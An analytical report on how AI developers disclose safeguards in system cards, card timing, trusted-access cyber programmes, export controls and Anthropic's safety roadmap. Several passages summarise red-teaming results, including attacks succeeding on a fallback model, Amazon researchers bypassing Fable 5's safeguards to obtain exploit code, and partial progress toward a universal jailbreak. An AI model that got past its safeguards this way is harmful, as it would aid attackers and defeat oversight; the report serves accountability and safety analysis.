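Companies began reporting dangerous abilities in detail before they began reporting how strong their safeguards are. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025. It found more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with human and AI baselines. It found moderate detail for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for DeepSeek R1. These tests help to establish whether a model needs safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work.

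Even detailed capability results can leave the basis for a release decision unclear. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use the model on demanding research tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons.

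Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. He calls the marginal judgements "a function of vibes", but concedes that they usually lead to good decisions. The objection is fair, because readers can't tell from a result that a release condition applied unless the company has also said what result would trigger it. OpenAI's card for Astra had the same weakness in its account of safeguards, because it gave a refusal score but no pass mark.

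Many published refusal rates also come from tests of the model alone. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, but Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it adds in its products. The figure is useful for judging the model's training, but it probably understates how well the finished product blocks misuse, and it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the classifiers.

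Testing the whole product can reveal problems that testing the main model alone would miss. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky request, the system may fall back to an older, less capable model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer's blog post about Fable 5.1, paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in the system card's own attack tests ran on this fallback model. The attackers had therefore got past a weaker model's defences, which limits the damage they could do. The cyber safeguards also interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks, which is why Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

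### Google's report and its sections on safeguards

Google DeepMind promises to publish the full results of its evaluations and its "mitigation plans" in long reports, with summaries in shorter model cards. The reports also need to include evidence that the safeguards were working on the day of release, because a plan doesn't prove that.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, comes closer than Anthropic's summary to separating the kinds of measure. Its chapter on mitigations has separate sections for:

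- model training;
- safeguards that operate while the model is answering;
- monitoring and account enforcement after launch;
- AI control, which limits the harm a misbehaving model could do;
- trusted access, including a scheme called the Fairwind Program.

The section on monitoring after launch covers, as its title indicates, what continues once people have the model. But the division between sections doesn't exactly match the division between release conditions and use restrictions. Safeguards that operate while the model answers also have to continue after launch, and a limit on trusted users may have been part of the reason for approving the release.

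Google tests what range of harmful requests its misuse safeguards handle (coverage evaluations) and how well they resist jailbreaks (adversarial robustness). The report has eight pages on these tests and 34 on the risk of misuse itself. Page counts are a crude measure, but these fit the general pattern of more evidence on model capabilities than on safeguards.

The two parts also cover different dangers. Google assesses Argon for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Its safeguard tests have sections on the first two but not on manipulation. Google's framework calls for mitigations when a model reaches a critical level, so this would be consistent with the framework if Argon fell below that level for manipulation.

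Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described a framework with four risk domains and only an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. The later Argon report has a wider scope, with a long part on loss of control that includes a section on the key assumptions behind Google's overall assessment. Such assumptions are worth publishing because outsiders can check later whether they still hold.

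### xAI and Meta

xAI writes its cards mainly about how a model behaves. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, the company sets out to assess safety "by measuring safety-relevant behaviors" in two areas, malicious use and loss of control. It then tests the model's dual-use abilities under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Such measurements can inform a decision to release, but they don't record what the decision required.

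xAI's earlier *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a similar problem with its wording. xAI writes that it is "committed to mitigating" the risks of its models and that it aims to reduce the risk of severe, large-scale harm. Neither phrase makes a safeguard a condition of release, because neither sets a point at which release must wait.

Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark, one of the documents covered in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. Meta's framework requires it to validate mitigations before deploying a model rated High, which gives the report a firmer basis than a voluntary summary would have. Meta's card for Llama 4, a year earlier, offered much less. Fortune described it as similar in length and detail to Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported that safety experts had criticised both.

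### When the safeguards change after publication

A system card describes safeguards at one moment, and Anthropic changed those on Fable 5 repeatedly in the first two months after launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, the day of launch, and its changelog records the first change on 11 June, a new version of the safeguards on frontier language model development. According to the changelog, requests that trigger the revised safeguard go to an Opus model instead.

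Anthropic followed good practice by marking the places where the card still discussed the earlier design, and anyone comparing the two versions can see that the safeguard changed. The launch-day edition is also worth keeping, because the main description in the later version covers the new safeguard rather than the one Anthropic described at release.

Users learned about another effect of the safeguards from outsiders. When Fable 5 returned in July after an export ban, many users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found the cause in a day. The model's weights were unchanged, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. The model's name had stayed the same, so nobody could have identified the cause from it.

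On 7 August, 59 days after launch, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards and announced the change in a product post. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users would get more help with learning biology and with everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results.

Anthropic presents the 85% cut as a reduction in false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguards wrongly stopped. A more accurate classifier can let those through and still block dangerous ones, so a large cut doesn't necessarily mean much weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy requires its classifiers to stay at least as robust as the 2025 system. The way to check this is to compare how many attacks succeed before and after the change, which the number of fallbacks doesn't show. The post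 is still useful to outsiders because it gives the date, direction and size of the change.

In an appendix to the August Risk Report, Anthropic describes its internal safeguards, which include monitoring its own staff's use of models and measures that can block an action, such as isolation and reviews of code changes. That summer, a reader would have needed the card, its changelog, the August post and the Risk Report to find the full set of standing safeguards for Fable 5.

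### How long after release do cards appear?

A card can inform the public at release only if it is available by then. The table covers releases from 2025 that drew criticism and several more recent ones, so it can't show how often cards are late.

| Model | Release | Card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
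| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (last updated) | Up to 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, for selected partners | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 |
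| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Not on Google's list on 23 November | Unknown |

A developer may publish a system card late even if its safeguards were ready at release. OpenAI first offered deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It published the card when it extended the feature to cheaper plans, and wrote there that it had done its safety testing before the first launch. Even if it did, paying customers used the agent for 23 days without the card's evidence to help them decide whether to trust it.

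The date listed for a card can be later than its first publication. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's public index, has a single column for the "published or updated date". It gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies a gap of 94 days, but the first version, preserved as Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April. xAI's card for Grok 4 carries only the date of its last update, and an earlier version might have existed. Google and xAI could remove the uncertainty by listing the first publication date beside the latest one.

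Argon's gap is less serious than the others. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that the model went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners, whom Google could have briefed privately. Google's public explanation, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), is dated 13 October, the same day as the card.

Carbon matters more because its release was broad. Google announced it on 28 October, calling it the company's "strongest model" and highlighting its cybersecurity abilities (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). On 10 November, Google opened it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Google's index still had no entry for it 13 days later. The newest entry was from 5 November, so the company may have published a card elsewhere without updating the page.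 Even so, readers can't rely on an index that lags behind releases to find out whether a card exists.

A system card published on the day of release lets the public check a company's reasoning soon after the decision, but it gives nobody outside the company time to object beforehand. Mowshowitz published his detailed reading of the Fable 5.2 card two days after launch, which is quick for a document of that size, but the model was already available to all users. The Mythos Preview card was better in this respect because it appeared while access was still limited, about two months before Fable 5, and Anthropic said it would use the findings to inform later releases and their safeguards.

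### Are "experimental" and "not frontier" good reasons?

Google explained the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro partly by calling the March release experimental. But in July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and three other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" within the scope of their commitments. The commitments covered models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time and made no exception for experimental ones.

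Fortune (2025) reported that Google was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model and claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A company can't easily claim that a model leads the industry and also that it is too experimental for a safety report. Google published a first version of the model's card in April and revised it in May and June. This weakens the better argument for not publishing a card for an experimental model, which is that the model may soon change and make the card out of date.

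At least one other model has no card because of this label. Google's index doesn't include a card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that the model "was released as an experimental model only". Under such a rule, a company's choice of label can determine whether the public gets a report, however many people use the model.

Google also told Fortune that it would publish a more complete safety report once per model family. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that specialised versions might then not be evaluated separately, although further training can make them behave quite differently from the original. Google has since done better than he feared, at least in the number of cards it publishes. Its index has separate entries for audio, image and computer-use versions, and for small and fast models.

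In the introduction to its April model card, Google wrote that it would publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By 9 May, it had removed that sentence from the introduction to the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). In the same passage of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google also left out its earlier promise of a technical report for each model family. It did publish separate framework reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Argon, so it has kept much of the practice but removed the sentences that would let someone hold it to a schedule.

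OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". This reason is easier to defend under the 2023 text. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, which the text gives as an example of the frontier, but by April 2025 OpenAI had released stronger reasoning models. The promise covered GPT-4.1 if GPT-4 was a fixed minimum, but not if the frontier moves with the industry. The text supports the second reading slightly better, because it refers to the "current" frontier.

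A model can be dangerous even if it is not the most capable one available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 acknowledges that the model did not advance the company's frontier, but Anthropic still assessed it and found that its alignment risk was very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic used the model's position behind the frontier as a reason to run only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, without human experts or participants, but it still published a system card. Lighter testing for a weaker model seems reasonable, but the public can judge that choice only if the company publishes an explanation.

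In *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when Claude 2 was its latest model, Anthropic promised to release model cards "as part of all future model releases". This promise is simpler than the one in the White House text because it has no test for frontier status and no exception for experiments, so checking it requires only a list of models and a list of cards.

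## When does limited access stand in for missing safeguards?

A company whose safeguards are not ready for the public can start by releasing a model to a few users it trusts. Choosing who gets access then reduces the risk that a classifier would otherwise have to reduce.

Limited access can stand in for missing safeguards only while the group with access stays small and trustworthy. Before opening the model to everyone, the company needs to add the safeguards it did without at first and decide again whether the model is safe to release. This second decision is easier to miss than the first because the company can expand access gradually, a few customers at a time.

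Limited access stands in for missing safeguards when a model has no public version because the company doesn't yet know how to make one safe. Claude Mythos Preview had no public version for two months in 2026 for this reason. Many trusted-access programmes instead relax safeguards for verified users of a model that the public can already use with safeguards on, which is an exception to a use restriction.

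### Two months of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April alongside a programme for using it to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

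For these partners, Anthropic monitored misuse but did not block it, so vetting the partners took the place of blocking. Its classifiers looked for prohibited uses such as building computer worms, high-risk work such as developing exploits, and common tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it let flagged exchanges through so that trusted defenders could do their work. In models for general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones.

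No written rule required this limit. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy also had no criteria for ending the limit. In the launch post, Anthropic gave only a general condition, that it had to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to test the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

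Anthropic wrote about the subject again in a 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) on 2 June, and in its launch post for Fable 5 a week later.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Anthropic on safeguards for general release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and over 40 other organisations | It needs to "make progress" |
| 22 May | About 50 partners | No company has strong enough ones |
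| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they meet security requirements | It has "yet to develop" them |
| 9 June | The public, for Fable 5; existing partners, for Mythos 5 | "now robust enough for a general release" |

### From "yet to develop" to release in a week

The last two rows are seven days apart. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from lacking sufficient safeguards in April to releasing a public version less than three months later, but the seven-day gap in June is more striking.

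Part of the explanation is that work on the safeguards was well advanced by 2 June. Anthropic later wrote that in the month before launch it had doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. But it also seems to have relaxed its requirements for release. On 2 June, it described the challenge as making safeguards "both strong and precise enough". A week later, it described safeguards that were strong but not precise. They were stricter than it wanted and sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8.

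In August, Anthropic explained that starting with a very broad biology classifier had let people use Fable 5 while research on a better one continued. The alternative was to hold the whole model back for longer. The trade is defensible because people could die if the classifier blocks too little, whereas blocking too much mostly inconveniences users. This was also a second kind of limited access, since in June Anthropic withheld a few fields from everyone rather than withholding the whole model from most people, as it had in April.

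Anthropic documented fairly well how it had met its April condition. It described the new classifiers and the fields they covered, and reported that over 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, but did not say how much progress would have meant the condition was not met.

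In June, the public got Fable, the protected version, but access to the Mythos models themselves remained limited. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still described the newest of them as available only to vetted organisations.

Anthropic then loosened that version. From 1 September, Fable 5.1 let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. The April plan had not called for blocking this kind of work, so the change brought the public model closer to what Anthropic first intended. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin elsewhere because the new model was more capable. It recorded the change in the model's system card, so outsiders can see when and why it was made.

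### Verified users at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, announced a programme for security professionals that combined better baseline safeguards for all users with a pilot of wider access for defenders. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations.

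The difference in scale partly reflects what each company was withholding. The public could already use the ordinary GPT-5.4, so OpenAI was only deciding who could use a version that refused fewer requests.

By October, Anthropic had a comparable system. It replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest.

| Level of access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks |
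|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access with GPT-5.5 | Verified defenders | Malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities and patches |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders | Fewer refusals; analysis of compiled software without its source code |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber | Users who pass stronger verification | Authorised attacks, including exploit development |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders, admitted in phases | Advanced cyber work with GPT-6 Astra |
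| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids |

Anthropic publishes its entry rules in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent example of its work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. It sets no target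 for Specialized Access, because it reviews each of those applications with the US government.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI applies "account-level controls" to GPT-5.5-Cyber. It already restricts and bans ordinary accounts, so it can presumably remove a verified user in the same way. In June 2026, customers found that the government could also end their access.

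### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to Fortune (2026), it directed federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government powerful models up to 30 days before a broader release. As Fortune describes it, the order concerned the government's own early access. By the end of June, officials were also deciding which customers could use particular models.

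The first case came on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs an export licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the step as unprecedented. The requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not enforce a narrower restriction and withdrew both models from everyone.

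Anthropic explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic repeated the exploit task with other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could do it. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no special ability, but still worked with the government on a new classifier. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

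Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier is the most likely reason, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for official testing. It did not say that the models' return had depended on these commitments.

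On 26 June, four days before the controls ended, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5, so the riskier version returned first. This suggests that officials cared more about who could use the model than about what its classifiers blocked. Anthropic reasoned the same way in April.

The decision to impose the controls was made quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed it and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). A fast procedure is useful if a model is doing harm, but this one cut off defenders along with everyone else because the letter also covered Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among both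 cybersecurity and tech customers.

### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before release. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. About 20 companies received the model when the preview began on 26 June.

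OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and said it limited access because the government asked it to. The limit apparently stood in for an official test that did not exist yet, since the administration was still building its framework for testing new models. OpenAI was not waiting for a classifier of its own.

The preview lasted 13 days. The administration cleared a wider launch on 7 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government and the companies were negotiating access case by case and in real time, which suggests that they had no fixed standard for release. According to The Information, Altman had told staff that the limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, and the short delay supports him. But if nobody stated the conditions for release,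 the next company cannot know how to meet them.

### What approved users can show a developer

The main argument for staged access is that it produces benefits and evidence while the danger is still contained. In Glasswing, for example, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. It had 1,752 of the most serious findings checked, mostly by independent security firms, and about 91% were real.

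According to the same update, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it was undercounting patches, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. CyberScoop cited a joint report by three security organisations which warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. A head start in finding flaws protects people only once the flaws are patched, so the right length for a limited release depends partly on how quickly maintainers can patch them.

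On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity only three months later, so defenders' clear lead was probably shorter than Anthropic had planned for. This strengthens the case for giving defenders early access, because withholding the model from everyone would have wasted that time.

Staged access reveals much less about safeguards. Vetted partners have little reason to attempt a jailbreak, and Anthropic was not blocking their requests. Their use could show which legitimate tasks set off the classifiers, but not whether blocking would stop a determined attacker. The Amazon report, which reached the government within three days of Fable 5's launch, concerned that question. Anthropic's plan to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model was a better way to answer it, because ordinary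 users and some hostile ones would encounter the blocks.

### Favoured customers, stolen logins and open-ended limits

When access is limited, somebody has to choose the approved users, and being chosen is valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had a public-interest reason for its choices. It estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But the first group also included large security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors had to wait.

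Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches, and which now runs on Mythos 5.2. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without applying for Mythos, which spreads some of the benefit. But Anthropic also decides what its potential competitors may sell. An outside firm needs separate approval from Anthropic to build a security product on the same model, and it cannot yet offer one in which customers prompt the model directly.

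Published entry rules reduce this problem, and the October tiers are a clear improvement on private lobbying, though they took a while to arrive. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "soon" widen access to Mythos 5 through a broader programme, and Axios noted that the company had given no timeline. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) recorded a partial expansion in August, and the three tiers opened on 6 October. Government selection can be harder to examine than company selection, because a customer whom officials leave out has no application form to cite.

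Restricted access can also reach the wrong people, since an approved organisation may have a dishonest employee or lose a password, and each new member adds to that risk. To reduce it, Anthropic requires users to have multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. If a Red Team or Specialized customer goes over its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. A stolen login is less serious than stolen weights because the company can cancel it. But the company has to notice the misuse first, and Anthropic lets some customers keep an exemption from its normal 30-day data retention, which leaves less data to examine afterwards.

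The hardest problem is how to end a limit on access. Anthropic set a condition for general release in April, but worded it so loosely that the company could write on 2 June that it had not been met and on 9 June that it had. The public has dates for Fable 5's return and GPT-5.6's wide release, but no stated test for either. Some vagueness is reasonable, because a precise threshold for jailbreaks might help attackers, and nobody knew in April what good safeguards for such a model would look like. A company could still state what kind of evidence it will require and who will judge it.

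The rules for the October tiers likewise don't list the conditions that would have to be met before Anthropic offered exploit development, or any other restricted ability, to everyone. They do list what an applicant must submit to move from Defense Access to Red Team Access.

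## How often have promised safeguards been late?

Nobody can reliably say how often promised safeguards have been late across the industry, because companies do not publish complete lists of them. The best partial record is Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals. Of the seven dated goals that had reached an outcome by October 2026, Anthropic clearly met three by the date it first set and four by the date it last set. No model's release depended on any of these seven goals.

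Elsewhere, the clearest cases of lateness involve documents and tests. When the question was whether a working safeguard was late, the company had usually reworded the promise beforehand or denied that it applied.

### Late, missing, changed or dropped

A promise can fail in four ways:

- *Late:* the company delivers after the date it gave.
- *Missing:* the event that should require the safeguard happens, for instance a model reaches a threshold, and the safeguard isn't there.
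- *Changed:* the company moves the date or rewrites the requirement before it falls due.
- *Dropped:* the company withdraws the promise.

A release condition can rarely be late, because it is tied to a trigger rather than a date. If the safeguard isn't ready when the trigger is met, the developer either delays the release or releases the model without it. Dated promises are mostly about documents, research and internal projects, so a missed deadline is weak evidence that a model was released without safeguards.

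A fair count of late safeguards needs both the first promised date and the latest one, because anyone who looks only at the latest text will count a postponed promise as kept. Postponing may be reasonable, and a company that announces the new date in advance has been open about the change.

### Why known scandals don't give a rate

News coverage doesn't show what share of their promises companies break, because a safeguard that arrives on time is seldom news. Ten reported broken promises would be half of 20 promises but only 5% of 200. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, runs a public dashboard of policy changes and violations, but it also leaves out the promises that companies kept.

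Scandals over missed deadlines also involve different kinds of promise. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators keep their work out of AI training, and aimed to have it in place by 2025. It missed that date, but the tool concerned copyright, so it doesn't belong in a count of late safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

Other failures may never come to light, because the company usually decides whether a trigger has been met. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. But if a company wrongly decided that a model fell short of a threshold, the safeguard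 would never be required, so outsiders would have no failure to report.

### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic's roadmap is more useful than a list of scandals because it also includes the goals that went well. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves each former goal with its earlier wordings and dates. The roadmap itself (Anthropic, 2026) logs 12 changes between 2 April and 19 October. The table covers every goal in both sources.

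| Goal | First date | Last date | What happened | By first date | By last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Same | Done 29 March | On time | On time |
| Choose ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Same | Done "by April 2nd" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Isolated-network project, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Done 30 September | 138 days late | On time |
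| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Same | Done 30 September | On time | On time |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Same | Done "by July 8th" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Same | Done 6 October 2026 | On time | On time |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Same | Retired 19 October | Not met | Not met |
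| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Same | Open | Not due | Not due |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Same | Open | Not due | Not due |
| Monitoring of critical internal development | 1 January 2027 | Same | Open | Not due | Not due |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | Same | Open | Not due | Not due |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Same | Open | Not due | Not due |

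Two completion dates are unclear. Anthropic may have chosen its security projects and finished its policy proposals on time and only logged them afterwards, or it may have been one day late with the projects and seven days late with the proposals. The share completed on time depends on whether these two are counted as late.

| Way of counting | By first date | By last date |
|---|---|---|
| Only clear cases count as on time | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
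| The two vague cases also count as on time | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

Including the red-teaming goal makes these figures slightly too favorable. It was due in January 2027 and counts only because it finished early, while open goals with the same date can't yet count as late. Without it, the strict shares fall to two of six and three of six. With so few goals, a single result changes the rate a lot, and four of the five open goals are due by mid-January.

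### What the dates leave out

The delayed security project was a study of how Anthropic's work would function on isolated networks under extreme security. Ten days before Phase 1 was due, Anthropic pushed the deadline back by four and a half months. It wanted to use the same resources for a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. Even if that reason was good, the goal can still be counted as 138 days late.

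The project also went better than Anthropic had expected. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and listed the controls it needed, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had done less on physical security, which was part of the original project, and it described the result as "broadly achieved".

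The red-teaming goal has the best evidence of success. Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human submissions to its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the humans in 23 of the 24 pairings and matched them in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. But Anthropic both set the test and judged the result, and the comparison it describes covers only biological weapons, while the goal also included chemical ones.

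Anthropic originally planned to publish changes to its Constitution, the public description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". It revised this goal once, in July, to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text, and later retired it. Anthropic called the revision a clarification, but it lets the 90 days start later.

Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it was due. It had kept the public text current and reported alignment assessments in its system cards. But it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and had stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing that other reviews missed. Anthropic did not record the goal as complete, though on a generous reading it was mostly met.

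The table leaves out small follow-up deadlines. For example, Anthropic promised only that, within six weeks of the data-retention report, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. It kept the promise on 5 May by announcing that it would not publish one. It had a larger data-retention project under way and thought that another dated goal would not help.

No release had to wait for these goals, but the roadmap links them loosely to what models can do. Anthropic thought it plausible that its models could dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November 2026, it told the US securities regulator that its models had met its threshold for automated research, a judgement based partly on models it expected to build. In the latest log, from 19 October, the goals for attack investigations and for monitoring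 internal development were still open. If the roadmap and the filing describe roughly the same level of ability, then by Anthropic's own judgement its models reached that level before some of the protections it wanted by that point were in place, though neither goal was overdue.

### Cases outside the roadmap

The next table lists the main documented cases from elsewhere. They are here because somebody noticed a problem, so they can't supply a rate.

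| Promise | Date or trigger | Outcome | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: updated framework within three months | 10 May 2025 | Late by 102 days | Did not acknowledge the missed date |
| Anthropic: evaluations every three months | 2024 | Late by 3 days | Reported it itself; minimal risk |
| Anthropic: trust to appoint three of five directors | November 2024 | Apparently late | None by publication |
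| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment at High in cybersecurity | 5 February 2026 | Missing, according to critics | They also require long-range autonomy |
| xAI: dishonesty below 50% | August 2025 | Missing, according to critics | The limit didn't apply to a coding model |
| Google: new evaluation after a material improvement | 12 February 2026 | Missing, according to critics | The earlier evaluation applied |
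| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | 22 May 2025 | Changed in October 2024 | A defined process governs changes |
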